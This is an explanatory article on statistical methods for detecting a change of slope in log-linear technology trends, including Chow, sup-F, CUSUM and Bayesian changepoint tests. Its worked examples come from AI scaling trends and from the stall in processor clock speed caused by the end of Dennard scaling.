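# Detecting the Bend in a Scaling Trend Before It Is Obvious

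## Straight-line trends on a log scale, and what counts as a bend

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, sometimes for decades. Such a trend is called log-linear because it plots as a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. Forecasters rely on these lines because they can extend one past the last data point to estimate when the technology will reach any given level. This works until the line bends. A bend is a change in the slope of the trend, downward or upward, and the date at which it happens is the changepoint. Almost anyone can see a bend ten years later, but it is harder to work out how soon a careful observer could have recognised it and how many false alarms that observer would have raised along the way.

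Most of the evidence comes from two technologies. Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs through each second, rose for decades and stopped rising around 2004, so its outcome is known. The trends in artificial intelligence are still unfolding, and some have recently sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, found that one measure of error in OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

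### Slope, yearly growth and doubling time

Take a quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 40% a year.

| Year | Value | Gain in value | Logarithm (base 10) | Gain in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 2.000 | – |
| 1 | 140 | 40 | 2.146 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 196 | 56 | 2.292 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 274 | 78 | 2.438 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 384 | 110 | 2.585 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 538 | 154 | 2.731 | 0.146 |

The yearly gain in value almost quadruples, while the gain in the logarithm stays put. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so if a quantity starts at y₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then

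log y(t) = log y₀ + t · log g,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope log g. With base-10 logarithms the unit of slope is the order of magnitude (OOM) per year, one order of magnitude being a factor of ten. The doubling time in months is 12 · log 2 divided by the slope, or about 3.61 divided by the slope.

People quote the same growth in different units, which makes it easy to misjudge a change. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, lets the reader switch between three units. METR prefers doubling times. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later essay, *METR Time Horizons*,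 put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models from 2024 onward.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Slope (OOM per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1.4× | 0.15 | 25 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.3× | 0.52 | 7 months |
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
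| Time horizon, models from 2024 on | about 10× | about 1.0 | 3.5 months |

Halving the doubling time doubles the slope and squares the yearly growth factor, so a factor of 3.3 becomes nearly 11. "Twice as fast" and "three times as much growth per year" can therefore describe the same bend.

Real data points scatter around the line, and this scatter is the noise. An analyst fits the line by regression, choosing the slope and intercept that minimize the sum of squared errors. Kwa and colleagues did this with the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date. They estimated that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. Even with six years of data and an assumed constant slope, the interval ran from about 20% below the estimated doubling time to 16% above it.

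### Four things that look like a bend

Suppose the 40% trend holds through year 5 and the next measurement comes in low. The slope may have dropped suddenly, or the trend may have begun to curve gradually towards a ceiling. The cause may also be a level shift, a one-off setback after which the old slope continues. Or the trend may be unchanged and the measurement low by chance. The table gives an invented example of each, showing the percentage by which each point differs from the old line.

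| Years after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope halves at once | −15 | −29 | −40 | −49 | −57 |
| Slope loses a fifth of its original value each year | −7 | −18 | −33 | −49 | −64 |
| Level shift worth half a year's growth | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Old trend with unlucky noise | −15 | −11 | +2 | −4 | +6 |

After one year, three of the four rows are identical. After two years the halved slope is clearly different, but the gradual curve, the level shift and the unlucky noise are still within seven percentage points of one another. If single points commonly miss the line by 10 or 15%, nobody could confidently tell these rows apart this early. The halved slope and the gradual curve match again in year 4, then diverge permanently because the technology with the halved slope is still growing by 18% a year while the other has stopped growing.

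Medical statisticians have a standard equation for this, which they use to judge whether a new policy changed, say, a rate of infection. In the form that *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* gives it,

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + ε.

Here T is the date of the interruption, D is 0 before it and 1 after it, and ε is the noise. The old slope is β₁, the level shift is β₂ and the change in slope is β₃. The comparison is always with the old line extended past T, not with the last point before it. *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* points out that an analyst may set β₂ or β₃ to zero, based on a prior assumption about what kind of change to expect. A policy analyst knows T, but a technology has no announced date of interruption, so a formal test usually has to estimate the changepoint as well, which makes the test weaker.

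A level shift and a change of slope affect a forecast very differently. OpenAI's model o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Reaching one working month, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours, would take about six and a half more doublings, or 3.7 years at their estimated pace. A one-off setback that halved the horizon would delay that date by one doubling, a little under seven months, while a slope half as steep would delay it by 3.7 years.

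Analysts can look at the same chart and disagree about whether it shows a jump or a change in slope. In November 2026, LessWrong user dprkay had an AI model redraw a METR chart of capability scores for Anthropic's models, both with various trend lines and without any (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). METR had argued that a jump alone could not explain the recent scores. dprkay thought that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted quite well.

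Gradual curves bring a further difficulty. The usual model is the logistic curve, an S-shape in which growth slows as the quantity y approaches a ceiling L:

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L).

Dividing both sides of the logistic equation by y gives the slope on a natural-log plot, k(1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling. The slope has fallen by only a twentieth of its starting value when y reaches 5% of the ceiling, and by half at the inflection point, when y reaches 50%. Growing from 5% to 50% takes a little over four of the original doubling times. For a technology that initially doubles every two years, the slope therefore declines gradually over more than eight years between those two points.

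A logistic curve falls below an exponential trend early, but some S-curves do not. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs one that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Early data from such a process contain no information about the ceiling, even with infinitely many noise-free measurements. The paper also fits logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolds. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of each forecast. Fitting an S-curve to a growing technology is likely to produce the same bias towards estimating that the slowdown is starting about now.

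A trend can also stay straight overall while its parts bend. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord raises the possibility that AI's long upward trend consists of stacked S-curves, with a new method taking over as each old one runs out. The gains from one method could then flatten while the overall trend continues as before.

### Compute, pretraining and reinforcement learning

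Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Most of the debate about AI trends is about what is gained by using more of it.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Its average prediction error on text it has not seen is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model sees the first three words and assigns a 50% probability to the fourth, the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. If it assigns 5%, the loss is 3.0. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in the text. Because the loss is already a logarithm,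 a straight downward line on an ordinary vertical axis means that perplexity is falling by a constant percentage for each equal step along the horizontal axis.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining, the developer rewards the model for successful answers or actions, such as a correct solution to a science problem or code that works. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from RL. A flat line for loss and a rising line for capability can therefore both be accurate.

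### Three claims that share the name "diminishing returns"

Increasing compute has brought diminishing returns in loss from the start. A scaling law is a fitted formula for this relation, in which each doubling of compute cuts the loss by a small, fixed percentage. In Tremlett and Ord, halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* warns that the familiar charts, with logarithms on both axes, make this look like steady progress without diminishing returns. Scaling laws already predict that each improvement will take more compute than the last, so the short note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* proposes using the phrase for returns worse than the known laws would predict.

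That still leaves room for confusion, and Ord separates three claims that people often run together.

The first is that compute is growing more slowly. Growth of 5× a year is 0.7 tenfold increases a year, and growth of 2.5× is 0.4. If growth in training compute slowed from 5× to 2.5× a year, and each tenfold increase stayed as useful as before, progress from compute would slow by about 43%. Such a slowdown is plausible because Epoch AI reports growth of 5× a year for training compute but 2.5× for the computing power of new AI chips, and training cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely.

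A second claim is that the scaling law has failed, meaning loss no longer falls with compute as the formula predicts. Testing this requires plotting loss against compute rather than date, because the trend over time depends on both the scaling law and the rate of spending. This is presumably why Raschka wants to see OpenAI's loss figures replotted with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The third claim is that each tenfold increase in compute is worth less in practice. This can be true even if the scaling law holds perfectly, because loss measures how well a model predicts text, while users care about the work it does. Ord holds a similar view. He is neutral on whether the laws will keep holding, but thinks that adding chips to pretraining is "running out of steam" as a way to get useful capabilities, and that RL will soon follow. In February 2026 he expected only a little slowing that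 year and an appreciable slowdown from 2027. It will take some years to check this prediction.

A slower trend over time is compatible with any of the three, and they call for different responses. More money could fix the first, but under the third it would buy less and less progress.

### The cost of calling a bend early or late

A forecaster who waits for certainty will detect a bend late. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the moment a test can report it at a stated error rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how far off a forecaster might be after missing a slowdown in compute. In their model, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. They used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from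 about 2028. AI models then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The model assumes that compute is the bottleneck in discovering better algorithms, which rules out AI research that speeds itself up, so the dates are best read as an illustration of how far a modest bend can move a milestone.

Attempts to call a bend early have also failed repeatedly. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected the many later forecasts of an imminent peak, and production kept rising past the predicted dates. Each was a false alarm, a reported change when the old trend was continuing, and anyone who relied on one planned for a shortage that did not come when predicted.

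The same dilemma applies to speed-ups. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the full trend since 2019 to a central date of mid-2029 for one-month tasks. The steeper trend of 2024–2025 pointed to 2027, or even late 2026, but it rested on only seven models, and they had little confidence in it. If the steeper trend was real, the forecast from the full trend would be about two years too late.

Every rule for detecting a bend trades speed against false alarms. In the invented example above, a forecaster who declares a bend at the first 15% shortfall detects the halved slope within a year, but also raises false alarms for the level shift and the unlucky noise. By the third year, the halved slope is easy to tell from both, but the technology is already 40% below the forecast.

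## Statistical tests for a change of slope, and how long they take

With a statistical test, an analyst sets the false-alarm rate in advance and accepts the detection delay that comes with it. An analyst who instead declares a bend at the first 15% shortfall does not know how often that rule will give a false alarm. Statistical tests differ mainly in how much the analyst must know beforehand, such as the date of the change or the exact slope of the old line.

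One invented series can illustrate most of the tests. A technology grows by 40% a year and is measured every quarter. The slope in natural logarithms is ln 1.4, or about 0.34 a year. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, so a typical measurement misses the line by about 15%. Growth stops after the sixth measurement. The table shows how far each measurement lies from the original trend line, in standard deviations of the noise.

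| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.7 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −2.9 | −2.7 |

### A known date: the Chow test

The Chow test is the classic test for a break at a date fixed in advance. The analyst fits one straight line to the whole series and adds up the squared errors, SSE₁. Next, the analyst fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up the squared errors again, SSE₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The econometrician Bruce Hansen sets out the statistic in a 2012 lecture, *Structural Breaks*:

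F = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂) / q] / [SSE₂ / (N − m)].

N is the number of data points, q is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, and m is the number of coefficients in the two-line model. For straight lines with free intercepts, q is 2 and m is 4.

In the invented series, splitting the data after quarter 6 cuts the squared error from 7.75 to 4.20, which gives an F of about 3.0. With so few points, F must exceed 4.74 to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. The test therefore still fails to detect a complete halt more than a year after it happened, even though the analyst supplied the right date. The six early points are too few to estimate the old slope precisely.

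The F threshold is exact only if the noise is normally distributed, independent from point to point and equally large before and after the break. The analyst must also have chosen the break date without looking at the data.

### An unknown date: the largest F

If the date of the break is unknown, the obvious approach is to run the Chow test at every possible date and keep the largest F. According to the manual for the statistics package Stata, this idea goes back to Richard Quandt in 1960. The usual thresholds for F are too low for this test, because the largest of many F values will often be high by chance. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out the distribution of the largest F when there is no break. The distribution is unusual because, without a break, there is no true date to estimate.

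Andrews (2003) published corrected thresholds under the same title. They apply to q · F in large samples when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data.

| Coefficients that may change | 5% threshold, date known | 5% threshold, date searched for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 11.72 |

For a single coefficient, the square root of the threshold is the number of standard errors by which the estimate must differ from zero. A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance error. Searching for the date of the bend raises the requirement from 1.96 standard errors to 2.95, so three is a sensible rule of thumb for a bend that nobody predicted.

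These thresholds assume that the explanatory variables fluctuate around a stable level. Calendar time keeps increasing, so the analyst should simulate the threshold for a trend line. Simulation also helps with short series. In an example from Hansen, the search for a break in a model of US economic growth from 1960 to 2011 gave a statistic of 27. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no break, was 0.008. When Hansen simulated many series with no break and ran the same search on each, the p-value rose to 0.106, and the apparent break was no longer significant.

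Leaving out the ends of the series is a serious limitation for anyone who wants an early warning. In twenty years of quarterly data, the last 15% is three years, so the search cannot place a break in that period. Leaving out 15% is recommended because a line through a handful of final points is too unstable to test this way. Hansen describes a separate test by Andrews for the end of a series. It measures how badly the last few points fit the model, then counts how many earlier stretches of the same length fit at least as badly. A low count is evidence of a recent change.

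According to Stata's manual, tests that average the F statistic over all dates have much more power than a test that uses only the largest F, and the simple average is optimal for small changes. However, an average does not show when the change happened.

Dating a break is a separate estimation problem. The usual estimate is the date that minimizes the squared error, and its estimated uncertainty can depend heavily on how it is calculated. Hansen compares two 90% intervals for the date when the volatility of US growth fell. One runs from the second to the fourth quarter of 1983. The other, designed to remain reliable when breaks are small, runs from late 1980 to late 1993.

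### Several breaks, and lines that join

A long technology trend may bend more than once. Checking every combination of break dates soon becomes slow, as there are 79,079 ways to place three breaks in a series of 80 points. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes a much faster method. The analyst first calculates the squared error of a line through every possible segment, of which there are at most 3,240 here. The analyst then finds the best division with one break for each end date, uses those results to find the best division with two breaks, and so on. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of points, however many breaks there are.

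An analyst can also find breaks one at a time by testing the whole series, splitting it at the estimated break date, and testing each part again.

Estima, which publishes econometrics software, warns that the Bai–Perron procedure cannot handle a trend line that changes slope without a jump in level. The procedure fits separate lines, which may not meet at the break. This matters for technology trends because a technology that slows down usually continues from the level it has reached.

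Segmented regression deals with this by forcing the lines to meet:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T) + noise.

Before the changepoint T the slope is b, and afterwards it is b + c. For each candidate T, the analyst fits a, b and c by least squares, then keeps the T with the smallest squared error. An extra bend always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

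BIC = N · ln(SSE/N) + p · ln N,

where p is the number of fitted parameters. The model with the lowest BIC wins. Adding one bend adds two parameters, c and T, so the penalty rises by 2 ln N.

In the invented series, the best-fitting pair of joined lines meets between quarters 6 and 7, with a squared error of 4.20, compared with 7.75 for a single line. The fit term improves by 6.7 and the penalty rises by 4.8, so BIC favours the bend by only 1.9. The Chow test rejected the same bend. BIC ranks models but does not set a false-alarm rate, so an analyst who needs a specific rate should run the whole selection procedure on simulated straight trends and count how often it finds a bend. The standard BIC formula also assumes independent noise of constant size.

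### Monitoring as data arrive: CUSUM

The methods so far test a finished series. Rerunning them after every new measurement adds another chance of a false alarm each time, so the overall false-alarm rate rises above 5%. Monitoring needs a different measure, the average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed.

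The best-known monitoring method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. To watch for a slowdown, the analyst expresses each new point as a deviation x from the old line, in units of the noise, and updates a running total:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) − x − k).

A shortfall makes −x positive, which raises the total S. Subtracting the allowance k at every step means that ordinary noise rarely accumulates, and S resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect. With k = 0.5 and h = 3.5, false alarms occur on average once every 200 points, or once every 50 years for quarterly data.

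| Quarter | Deviation x | −x − 0.5 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | +0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| 6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | −1.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | −1.4 | +0.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | −2.9 | +2.4 | **4.3** |
| 11 | −2.7 | +2.2 | 6.5 |

The total passes 3.5 in quarter 10, one year after growth stopped. The changepoint is usually estimated as the first point after the total was last zero, which here is quarter 8, one quarter late. CUSUM succeeds where the Chow test failed because the analyst gave it the old line and the size of the noise. If that line came from a short or unrepresentative record, the deviations would drift and the total would eventually cross the threshold even without a bend.

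Watching for speed-ups as well requires a second total with the signs reversed. Two totals would produce twice as many false alarms at the same h, so Bourazas raises h to 4.17 to keep the average at one false alarm per 200 points.

At each step, CUSUM adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the new point fits the changed process than the original process (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). For independent data and a sudden shift of known size, a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate. This guarantee does not strictly apply to a bend, because the shortfall grows over time. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, tried the ordinary CUSUM on gradually degrading aircraft engines. The CUSUM statistic rose reasonably fast but gave a poor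 estimate of when the change began, and a statistic that gave later deviations more weight did better.

Differencing a series means tracking its growth from one period to the next. This turns a change of slope into a simple shift in the average, but it doubles the variance of the noise. In the invented series, the halt lowers each quarter's expected growth by 0.084, while the noise in a quarterly difference is 0.21. Charts of quarterly growth rates can therefore hide a bend that is plain in a chart of levels.

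### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM produces an alarm or no alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible "run length", the time since the last changepoint. When a new point arrives, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each run length, use the data from that run alone to calculate how probable the new point was.
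2. Multiply that by the run's previous probability and by 1 − H, where H is the assumed chance of a changepoint at each step. This gives the weight for the run continuing.
3. Add up the corresponding products with H in place of 1 − H. This gives the weight for a new run starting.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they become probabilities again.

Suppose an analyst expects a change about once in 40 quarters, so H is 2.5%, and the next two deviations are −2.9 and −2.7. To keep the arithmetic short, this example covers only a changepoint just before those two points. Under the old line, deviations have a standard deviation of 1. A new run could settle at many levels, so its first point has a larger standard deviation, say 3. The first low point is then 14 times as probable under a new run, which raises the probability of a change from 2.5% to 26%. The second raises it to about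 91%. An analyst who had expected a change only once in 400 quarters would put the probability at 49% after the same two points.

The main objection to the method is that its results depend on H. This is also its attraction, because choosing H makes the analyst state how common bends are. Adams and MacKay chose an average of 250 observations between changes for stock returns and for measurements from a well, and 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters. Their model treats the data within each run as independent draws from one distribution. A rising trend violates that assumption, so an analyst would have to replace the constant average in each run with a fitted line. A new line can't predict precisely until it has been fitted to several points, which slows detection.

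### How long detection takes

The delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose the analyst knows the old line and the date of the change, and subtracts the old line from the data. If the slope falls by d a year, then t years later the expected deviation is −d·t, with noise of standard deviation s around it. The least-squares estimate of d has a variance of s² divided by the sum of the squared times, Σt². With n points a year for τ years,

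Σt² ≈ n · ∫₀^τ t² dt = nτ³/3,

so the standard error of the estimated change is √(3s²/(nτ³)). Detection at z standard errors requires d to equal z times this amount. Solving for τ gives

τ = (3z²s² / (nd²))^(1/3).

If the analyst gives the new segment its own intercept to allow for a level shift at the changepoint, the sum of squared deviations of the times from their mean replaces Σt². This sum is only nτ³/12, so 12 replaces 3. Detecting a bend therefore takes 59% longer if the analyst must also rule out a one-off setback than if they assume none occurred.

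For 40% growth that stops abruptly, d = 0.34, s = 0.15, n = 4 and z = 3. The expression in the brackets is about 1.34, and its cube root gives a delay of 1.1 years. With a free intercept, the delay is about 1.75 years. The technology is then 31% below the old forecast in the first case and 45% below in the second. The average estimate only reaches the threshold at these times, so a real bend has only about an even chance of being detected by then. For a 90% chance, z in the formula has to rise from 3 to about 4.3, which lengthens the delays to 1.4 and 2.2 years.

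Cao and colleagues derived the same cube-root law for monitoring with an unknown changepoint, and their simulations agreed with it closely. The cube root appears because data accumulate and deviations grow as time passes after a bend, so waiting twice as long gives eight times the statistical information.

Better data shorten the delay less than proportionally. Halving the noise shortens it by 37%, and measuring monthly instead of quarterly shortens it by 31%, provided the extra points are independent. Halving d lengthens the delay by 59%. A slowdown in growth from 40% to 18% a year takes 1.75 or 2.8 years to detect.

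Noise is often correlated, so that a high measurement tends to follow another high one. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, studied this for environmental measurements such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. Their formula for the years of monthly data needed to detect a trend ω is

years = [(3.3 · s/ω) · √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3),

where φ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next. The factor 3.3 gives a 90% chance of passing a threshold of two standard errors. Without correlation, this is exactly the free-intercept formula above with n = 12 and z = 3.3. A correlation of 0.5 multiplies the delay by about 1.44. For a trend of 5% per decade and monthly noise of 10%, Weatherhead and colleagues calculated 16.3 years without correlation and 23.4 years with it.

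Applying the same factor to the quarterly example gives the following delays in years. The rows for correlated noise are approximate because there are so few points.

| Change in growth | Correlation of noise | Old line and date known | Free intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 0% | 0 | 1.1 | 1.75 |
| 40% to 18% | 0 | 1.75 | 2.8 |
| 40% to 0% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 40% to 18% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

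All of these figures take the old line as certain. If the analyst estimates it from L years of data, its slope has an error of its own. Adding the two variances gives

1/τ³ = 1/τ₀³ − 1/L³,

where τ₀ is the free-intercept delay with a perfectly known old slope. With three years of earlier data, the 1.75 years become 1.9, and with two years they become 2.5. With less than 1.75 years of earlier data, the average estimate never reaches three standard errors, however long the analyst waits. The invented series has only six quarters before the halt, which is why the Chow test had so little chance. The same limit applies to new AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that one of its four measures had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, leaving little power to detect a break.

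### Ways to find a bend that is not there

People usually test for a bend because they have seen one in a chart. If they then run a Chow test at the date where the line seems to turn, they have already searched for the date by eye, so the threshold for a date fixed in advance is too low. Using the one-coefficient threshold of 3.84 after a full search gives a false alarm about one time in three, instead of the intended one in twenty. Choosing where the series starts after looking at the data has a similar effect, because an unusually high or low first point tilts the line fitted before the bend.

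Testing many series makes a false alarm more likely. Among twenty independent trends that have not changed, the chance that at least one shows a significant change at the 5% level is 64%. An analyst can bring the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5% by testing each series at 0.25%, but this raises the threshold for a change at a known date from 1.96 to about 3.0 standard errors and lengthens each detection delay by a third. The correction works only if the analyst counts every series anyone examined, including those that nobody published because they looked straight.

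Many technology charts show only record-holders, the products that beat everything before them. Such a series can never fall, and it gains no new points during a complete stall, so a regression on the records misses the stall. The number of products also affects the record. If quality varies randomly around an unchanged average, the best of four products is expected to be 1.03 standard deviations above that average, and the best of ten 1.54. More frequent releases can therefore look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by preparing its data in four ways, including one that interpolates between records day by day.

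Interpolation reduces the influence of release frequency but adds no information. The n in the delay formula counts independent points, so a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours cuts it to about a third. Products built on the same underlying technology may share most of their noise. The correlation is also hard to estimate. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that detecting a trend in an ozone record from Tateno, Japan, would take 13.6 years. With the correlation estimated from only two years of monthly data, the 95% interval for that figure was 9 to 20 years.

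In an extreme case, called a unit root, each shock permanently moves the level from which growth continues. A series with a unit root wanders away from any fixed line and easily appears to bend repeatedly. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that separate unit roots from broken trends among the field's three major innovations. If every quarterly shock of about 15% in the example were permanent, detecting the complete halt at three standard errors would take about seven years instead of 1.1.

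### The price of fewer false alarms

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a simulation in which the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of the noise after observation 500. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112.

For a sudden shift and independent data, there is a limit that no method can beat when false alarms are rare. If γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, the delay is at least about

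ln γ / D,

where D is the average evidence that each new observation provides, measured by how far the distributions before and after the change differ. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies this theory to errors in language-model output, explains the formula as a budget. Keeping false alarms to one in γ observations requires ln γ units of evidence, so dividing by the evidence per observation gives the waiting time.

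Guarding more strictly against false alarms adds fairly little delay, because the delay grows only with ln γ. It adds even less for a bend, where evidence grows with the cube of time, so the delay grows only with the cube root of ln γ. The CUSUM example shows how little delay a stricter threshold can add. Its thresholds, for k = 0.5, come from Bourazas.

| Average time between false alarms, quarterly data | Threshold h | Alarm in the invented series |
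|---|---|---|
| 12.5 years | 2.2 | 12 months after the halt |
| 50 years | 3.5 | 12 months after the halt |
| 125 years | 4.4 | 15 months after the halt |
| 250 years | 5.1 | 15 months after the halt |

In this series, making false alarms twenty times rarer delays detection by one quarter. When the bend is steep and the old trend is well measured, there is little reason to accept a loose threshold. A shallow bend can take years to detect even with the loosest threshold in the table.

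The times between false alarms are accurate only if the noise is independent. Bourazas reports that a chart designed to give one false alarm every 200 points gave one every 38 points on data with a correlation of 0.5. For quarterly data, that is a false alarm every nine and a half years instead of every fifty. The standard remedy is to model the correlation and monitor what remains, but that requires a record of the old trend long enough to estimate the correlation.

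## Clock speed: the physical limits and the engineers who warned of them

A statistical test can detect a bend only some time after it has happened. People who know why a technology is improving can sometimes predict one by working out when the causes will run out. Between 1995 and 2002, several chip engineers did this for processor clock speed, which stopped rising around 2004. They published their reasoning and numbers, but the industry's official roadmap and even some of these engineers still forecast much faster clocks.

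### The clock cycle and Dennard scaling

A processor works in steps, and a clock signal sets the pace. At each tick, small circuits called latches store the results of the last step and pass them to the next set of logic gates, which compute simple functions such as AND and NOT. The signals must get through these gates and reach the next latches before the following tick. The time between ticks is therefore roughly

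clock period = delay of one gate × number of gates in a row + overhead,

and the clock speed is one divided by the period. A period of one billionth of a second gives 1 GHz. Designers who want a faster clock can speed up the gates or put fewer of them between one set of latches and the next.

Gates consist of transistors, which are electrical switches. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control electrode rises above a threshold, and the current that then flows charges the input of the next gate. The charge needed per volt is the input's capacitance, C. With a supply voltage V and a current I, charging takes time proportional to CV/I and uses energy proportional to CV², so a gate that switches f times a second consumes power proportional to CV²f.

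Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide both the dimensions and the voltages of a circuit by the same factor κ:

1. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same, so electrons move through the transistor at the same speed as before.
2. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. Area falls by κ² and thickness by κ, so C falls by κ.
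3. The current also falls by κ. The delay CV/I therefore falls by κ, and the clock can run κ times as fast.
4. The power of each gate, CV²f, changes by (1/κ)(1/κ²)(κ) = 1/κ².
5. The gate takes up 1/κ² of its old area, so the power per unit of area does not change.

Under this rule, now known as Dennard scaling, engineers could fit κ² times as many gates on a chip and run them κ times as fast without making the chip harder to cool. Dennard and colleagues tested it by building transistors with an insulating layer a fifth as thick as usual. When they plotted the small transistor's voltages and currents on scales five times finer, its curves closely matched those of the large one.

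A new generation of chip technology typically shrinks dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size, which makes κ about 1.4. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) works through the arithmetic for two cases, one in which the voltage also falls and one in which it stays the same. The last column of the table adds a third case, in which the voltage falls but designers double the clock speed.

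| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Constant voltage | Voltage scaled, clock doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage V | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Capacitance C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clock speed f | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2 |
| Power per gate, CV²f | 0.49 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Area per gate | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Dennard scaling keeps chips cool only if the voltage keeps falling and designers raise clock speed by no more than the gain from smaller transistors. By the late 1990s, designers were exceeding that gain, and the voltage was about to stop falling.

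### Leakage and wires

A transistor that is switched off still conducts a little. Electrons have a range of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that is supposed to stop them. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that this leakage current depends exponentially on the threshold voltage:

leakage ∝ exp(−V_th / (α · kT/q)).

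Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, q is the charge of an electron and α is about 1.3. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, regardless of the transistor's size. In practice, leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold voltage falls by 100 millivolts.

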